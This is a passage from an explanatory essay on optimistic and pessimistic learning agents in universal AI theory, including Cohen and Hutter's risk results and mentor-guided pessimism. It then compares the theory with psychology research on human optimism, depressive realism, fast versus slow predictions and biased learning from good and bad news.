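Cohen and colleagues go further and argue that the pursuit of asymptotic optimality is itself dangerous. They consider agents that achieve it in every computable environment, and assume that the true environment offers no way to get close to the maximum reward forever. For any event, including the agent's destruction, they prove that an agent with the strong form will either bring it about or lose the ability to do so, with probability 1. (A slightly weaker result holds for the weak form.)

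This is because such an agent must keep trying everything. If it stopped trying some sequence of actions, it would ignore the possibility that one more attempt would bring maximum reward forever. An environment that worked this way would be computable and would fit everything the agent had seen. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 of them. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

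The theorem doesn't apply directly to an optimist with a finite set of hypotheses. Such an agent can run out of reasons to take risks, but it is especially attracted to any hypothesis under which one more attempt leads to heaven. Its safety therefore depends on which hypotheses its designer includes.

Sunehag and Hutter suggest combining optimism with caution. The agent would first rule out every action that leads to disaster under any of its hypotheses, then choose optimistically among the rest. The guarantees would apply to the remaining actions, although the agent might have ruled out the best one. In the heaven-and-hell example, it would rule out both actions and have to reconsider them. The same would happen with a set of hypotheses as broad as AIXI's, because every action ends in disaster under some program. The suggestion works only if the designer already knows enough to leave such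 programs out.

### Pessimistic agents

Swapping acceptance and rejection in the axioms for weak rationality gives axioms for a pessimistic agent, which accepts a bet only if every distribution in its set favours it. Sunehag and Hutter prefer optimism because an agent has to take risks to gain experience. They note that researchers usually pair sets of distributions with caution when the task is only to predict.

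*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the optimistic agent with a pessimistic one. The agent collects its most probable hypotheses until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%, then follows the policy with the best worst case among them. On the row of squares it would stay at home, since it could lose 6.1 by walking. So that it can still learn, it has a mentor, who may be a human. The agent sometimes hands control to the mentor, and is more likely to do so when the mentor might earn much more than the agent's own cautious plan would.

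They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of its asking for help falls to zero. For any event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will also, with high probability, never be the first to cause it. The agent's designers don't have to specify the event in advance. However, they give up the guarantee of optimal behaviour, because an agent with a timid mentor may never explore far enough to find the best rewards. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent, Mentee, also leaves exploration to a mentor. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

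Pessimism, too, has a weakness when the prior is bad. If an agent held both the dogmatic prior and the ordinary mixture, and planned for whichever was worse, it would follow the dogma as long as doing so brought a modest reward.

Recent work with sets of probabilities has mostly been pessimistic. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) evaluates plans by their lowest expected reward across a set of models. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies learning under a similar worst-case standard and notes that natural axioms about preferences can justify it.

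AIXI is already somewhat pessimistic. Some of the programs in its mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities it assigns to what happens next can add up to less than 1. Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose treating it as ignorance instead, which gives a set of distributions, one for each way of allocating the missing probability. They show that when rewards are never negative and can be 0, AIXI's standard value is the lowest expected value in this set, because in the worst case the agent receives zero reward from then on, which has the same value as death.

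The choice of how to fill in the missing probability can change what the agent does. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so a perfect future is worth 10. One action has a value of 5 with no missing probability. Another leaves 10% of the probability missing and is worth 5 in the remaining cases. Filling the gap with the worst outcome makes the second action worth 4.5, and filling it with the best makes it worth 5.5. Standard AIXI would therefore avoid the action with missing probability, and an optimist would try it. Wyeth and Hutter state that treating the gap as ignorance does not in itself justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability.

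## Does the theory fit what is known about human optimism?

A proof that optimism suits a learning agent does not show that people are optimistic for the same reason. In their 2014 abstract, Sunehag and Hutter take two claims from psychology, that optimism is normal in healthy people and that it is associated with success. In their title, they add a third, that optimism belongs in a dual-process account. The evidence for each claim is quite different, and much of it appeared after 2014.

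### Are only depressed people realistic?

Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, argued that healthy people typically see themselves too favourably, exaggerate their control over events and expect too much of the future. For example, people tend to believe that they drive better than others, and they act as if they have more control over dice they throw themselves. Taylor and Brown linked these illusions to happiness, care for others and productive work.

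It is hard to show that a person's view of the future is an illusion, because nobody knows how that person's life will turn out. Taylor and Brown therefore looked for groups in which most people expect their own future to be better than most other people's. This method can show that a group as a whole is too hopeful, but some of its members may be right.

They were more careful about depression than Sunehag and Hutter. They called the evidence that moderately depressed people have a more balanced view of themselves "suggestive", and noted that depressed people do not always judge their control more accurately. Neither point implies that everyone else is unrealistic.

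The best-known evidence for "depressive realism" is a 1979 experiment by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* describes how students could press a button to try to turn on a light, which came on regardless of what they did. Mildly depressed students were better at noticing that they had no control.

Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, tried to replicate this result in a preregistered study of 246 online workers and 134 students. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose whether to press a button and then saw either a lightbulb or a black box. In two versions, the button did nothing, and the light came on in a quarter of the rounds in one and three quarters in the other. In another version, pressing the button gave some control over the light. Dev and colleagues found no evidence that people with more depressive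 symptoms judged their control more accurately or were less overconfident about their scores on an intelligence test. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, the more depressed online workers overestimated their control, perhaps because of anxiety.

Dev and colleagues measured symptoms with a questionnaire, so their participants may not have had clinical depression. However, *Testing for depressive realism in a clinically depressed sample* also reports no difference between depressed and other participants, and both groups overestimated their control.

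*Illusions of causality*, by contrast, describes depressive realism as an effect that researchers have replicated under many conditions, and suggests that it arises because depressed people are more passive. Suppose a light comes on in three quarters of rounds whether or not anyone presses a button. Someone who presses it in 36 of 40 rounds will see about 27 lights after pressing and have only four other rounds for comparison. Someone who presses it half the time has 20 rounds of each kind and can more easily see that the button does nothing.

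If this explanation is right, the illusion of control is a good example of Sunehag and Hutter's central claim. A person who wants the light on and loses nothing by pressing the button can believe forever that it works and be no worse off. But the same example counts against their claim about exploration, because the hopeful person learns less than the passive one.

### Does optimism help people succeed?

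Simulations by Neumann, Rafferty and Griffiths support the idea that optimism can improve decisions. A simulated decision maker with limited foresight could do better across a range of environments if it was too optimistic.

This can happen when optimism makes up for short-sightedness. Suppose a woman can pay £1,000 for a course that she has an even chance of passing. If she passes, she will earn an extra £1,500 a year for ten years. If she considers only the first year, the course has an expected benefit of £750, so she declines it. If she believes that her chance of passing is 80%, the expected benefit rises to £1,200 and she enrols. Over ten years, the course is actually worth £6,500 on average after the fee, so enrolling is the right decision. Her optimism helps her even if the course teaches her nothing about her chances, so the benefit does not depend on exploration. But if the extra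 pay lasted only one year, the same optimism would cost her £250 on average.

Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, tested whether optimism improves performance as much as people think. They first asked participants how optimistic people should be, for example what Jane should believe about her new business if its chance of success is 65%. Participants recommended more optimism when Jane needed motivation to work hard than when she had decisions to make.

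Tenney and colleagues then gave people feedback on a practice test to make them more or less optimistic about the real one. One test involved guessing ages, and another involved mathematics. Other participants predicted how much difference the optimism would make. Across these experiments and a later one on persistence, optimism made people persist longer but improved their performance less than others expected. Tenney and colleagues also describe a 1990 experiment in which feedback changed the confidence of 64 undergraduates, which affected how many problems they completed but not how many they got right.

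These results do not contradict Sunehag and Hutter's theory, in which optimism benefits an agent by changing which actions it chooses, not how well it carries them out. Someone guessing ages has no unexplored option to discover. The effect on persistence is more relevant, but persistence is useful only if the goal is worth pursuing. Tenney and colleagues point out that overly optimistic entrepreneurs lose a lot of money on businesses that fail.

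Bortolotti (2018), in *Optimism, agency and success*, offers another explanation of how optimism helps people, based on motivation. She argues that optimistic beliefs help people reach their goals when those beliefs support their sense that they are competent and that their goals are desirable and attainable. Motivation plays no such role in Sunehag and Hutter's agent, which always follows the policy it has chosen. Optimism could therefore be linked to success in people even if it didn't help them explore.

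### Fast and slow predictions

If optimism belongs in a dual-process account, how optimistic people are should depend on whether they think quickly or slowly. Sjåstad and Baumeister (2020), in *Fast optimism, slow realism?*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 2,116 people. They randomly assigned participants to make predictions under time pressure or after a delay, and the fast predictions were more optimistic.

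A later version of the work, with five experiments and 3,213 people in the United States and Norway, shows some limits to the effect. Both the fast and slow groups thought that good events were more likely to happen to them than to others, so slow thought reduced optimism without removing it. Fast predictions were more optimistic about the person making them, but not about the average person. There was also some evidence that reflection helped only people who already had a fairly accurate idea of how often things happen to others. Someone who thinks that almost every new café succeeds may remain too hopeful about their own even after long thought.

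Baumeister, Vohs and Oettingen (2016) had proposed a reason for this pattern in *Pragmatic prospection*. They argue that people think about the future to guide their actions. In their account, people first imagine what they want to happen, which makes their thoughts optimistic, and then work out how to achieve it, which draws their attention to obstacles.

*Looking on the (B)right side of life* (Dawson, 2023) compared the financial expectations of 36,312 people in the United Kingdom with their later financial outcomes, using annual data over a decade. Other things being equal, people with the highest cognitive ability were 22% more likely to be realistic than those with the lowest, and their optimism was 34.8% lower. They were also 53.2% more likely to be pessimistic, which is a mistake in the other direction. In PsyPost's *Financial optimism linked to lower cognitive ability*, Dawson suggests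 that people are naturally optimistic and that intelligence makes it easier to override this. The study did not change anyone's cognitive ability, so it gives weaker evidence about causes than Sjåstad and Baumeister's experiments.

Sunehag and Hutter's agent only partly fits these findings. Its optimism lies in the decision function, the part that most resembles slow, deliberate thought. If people decided this way, more time to think could make them more optimistic, because they might find a better plan or a more favourable hypothesis. Sjåstad and Baumeister found that people were less optimistic when they had more time to think.

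The theory fits better if the fast process generates hopeful hypotheses and the slow one examines them. But people in the experiments became less optimistic by thinking, without seeing new outcomes. The formal agent discards a favourable hypothesis only when observations count against it. It has no step for assessing a hypothesis as possible but unlikely.

The researchers also measured what people expected to happen. Sjåstad and Baumeister asked for predictions, and Dawson used expectations, but an optimistic decision function does not require an optimistic prediction. For example, a man might try a new restaurant because it could be better than his usual one, even though he thinks it will probably be worse. He would be recorded as a realist in a survey of his expectations.

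The psychologist Wim De Neys has criticised the division between fast and slow thought. Dual-process theories often attribute certain answers to slow thought alone, but experiments show that people can reach many of them intuitively. De Neys also argues that the theories do not adequately explain how the mind knows when to switch from fast to slow thinking. If some people's first guesses are already realistic, we cannot tell which part of the mind is responsible for optimism from speed alone.

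*A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories* gives a reason to keep the division in some form. It argues that the best number of systems depends on how much situations vary and how hard it is to decide which system to use. One system might be enough if every decision were equally urgent and difficult, but a second becomes worthwhile when some decisions need an instant response and others benefit from careful thought. This could explain why people have both a fast process and a slow one, but it does not explain why the fast one should be optimistic.

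### What people do with bad news

Sunehag and Hutter's agent drops an optimistic hypothesis as soon as the evidence is clearly against it, but many people seem to treat bad news differently.

In *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning* (2017), Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues asked 50 people to choose between pairs of symbols. Each symbol had a fixed 25% or 75% chance of winning €0.50. Participants saw each pair 24 times and had to learn from experience which symbols were better.

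Lefebvre and colleagues modelled the choices by assuming that people move their estimate of a symbol's value part of the way towards each new result. The *learning rate* is the fraction of the distance they move. On average it was 0.36 after results that were better than expected and 0.22 after results that were worse. On a scale where a certain win counts as 1, someone who rated a symbol at 0.5 would raise the rating to 0.68 after a win but lower it only to 0.39 after a failure. The same bias appeared in a second experiment with 35 people, who lost €0.50 when they failed to win.

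Individuals varied widely around the average. For half of the first group, a model with a single learning rate fit better. In the other half, the learning rate averaged 0.27 for good news and only 0.04 for bad news. A person with those two rates would, in the long run, give a symbol that wins 25% of the time an average rating of about 0.69, and further experience would not correct it. Sunehag and Hutter's agent could start with an equally hopeful hypothesis, under which the symbol wins 69% of the time. But if the agent also had the correct hypothesis and used a threshold of 0.01, it would usually drop the hopeful one after about a dozen tries.

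The optimistic learners also explored less. When both symbols in a pair won only 25% of the time, they chose their favourite in 73% of trials, compared with 62% for the unbiased learners. Lefebvre and colleagues also found that the optimistic learners chose less randomly. This is compatible with Sunehag and Hutter's theory, because their agent does not choose at random either. The learners' attachment to a poor symbol is harder to reconcile with the theory. After several failures, a formal optimist would try the other symbol, because there would be less evidence against a favourable hypothesis about that one.

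Lefebvre and colleagues mention another possible reason for this bias to have evolved, different from the one Sunehag and Hutter give. In some environments where rewards are rare, a simulated learner that gives more weight to good news can do better than an unbiased one.

Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, studied how people explain bad results. Participants had 800 milliseconds to hit a cartoon mole on a touchscreen. In some parts of the game, the feedback depended on how close they came to the mole's centre, and in others it was random. The game switched between the two without warning, and after each hit participants said which rule they thought applied.

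The 51 people in the main analysis did better than chance, but they tended to credit good feedback to their skill and blame bad feedback on randomness. Okamoto and colleagues' model suggests that they gave more weight to good feedback and also overestimated their own accuracy. They judged their hits as if a good hit could land almost twice as far from the centre as it really could. This overestimate explained more of their behaviour than the extra weight they gave to good feedback.

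An inflated view of one's skill can survive bad feedback in this game. A player who believes a hit was good, and then receives bad feedback, has reason to conclude that the feedback is random. The player gives up one hypothesis about the game but keeps the inflated view. Sunehag and Hutter's agent could do something similar if its candidates included a hypothesis that combined good aim with random feedback. So whether evidence corrects an optimist depends on which hypotheses are available as well as on the rule for discarding them.

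Stankevicius and colleagues found a kind of optimism that is closer to the formal agent's. They gave 51 people a standard optimism questionnaire, then showed them abstract patterns followed by either a full treasure chest or an empty one. After about four showings of a pattern, participants chose between it and a square with a stated chance of reward. The results implied that optimists initially expected a reward 47% of the time, and pessimists 33%. When a new group saw each pattern about ten times, the difference between optimists and pessimists disappeared. Optimism was not related to how quickly people learned from good or bad news.

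This supports the view that experience can overcome optimism, but it does not show that optimism leads to exploration, because participants did not choose which patterns they watched and received no feedback on their later choices. The optimists' average expectation was also slightly below one half, so they were optimistic only compared with the pessimists. When Stankevicius and colleagues repeated the experiment with losses instead of rewards, optimists and pessimists behaved alike.

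The difference between watching and choosing might explain why the two sets of results disagree. In Lefebvre and colleagues' task, a win was good news and also confirmed that the participant had made a good choice, so the researchers could not tell which of these made people learn more from wins. If people discount bad news mainly about their own choices, this is a problem for Sunehag and Hutter's account, because their agent learns by acting.

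### How to tell exploration from biased updating

A direct test would repeat Stankevicius and colleagues' experiment, but with people choosing which patterns to see and collecting the rewards as they go. If optimism serves exploration, optimists should try unfamiliar patterns sooner, and their overestimates should shrink as they gain experience. If it comes from biased updating, they should continue to overestimate the patterns they choose most often, even after hundreds of trials.

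Researchers could also make a participant's favourite option worse halfway through an experiment. An optimist of Sunehag and Hutter's kind should switch once the evidence is clear, especially if there are untried alternatives, while someone who discounts bad news should stick with the option for too long.

An experiment would need to record both people's beliefs and their decisions to find out which are optimistic. In the earlier example, one option returns between 0.7 and 0.8 and the other returns between 0.2 and 0.85. People who describe both ranges accurately and expect less from the second option, but still choose it, are making an optimistic decision without an optimistic prediction. People whose optimism comes from biased updating would choose the second option only if they had come to expect more from it than from the first.

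Telling participants that they have only one choice left would distinguish Sunehag and Hutter's rule from deliberate exploration. Someone who had been choosing the uncertain option to learn about it would no longer have a reason to, and should switch to the safer one. An optimistic agent following Sunehag and Hutter's rule would still choose the uncertain option, because it does not calculate the value of information.
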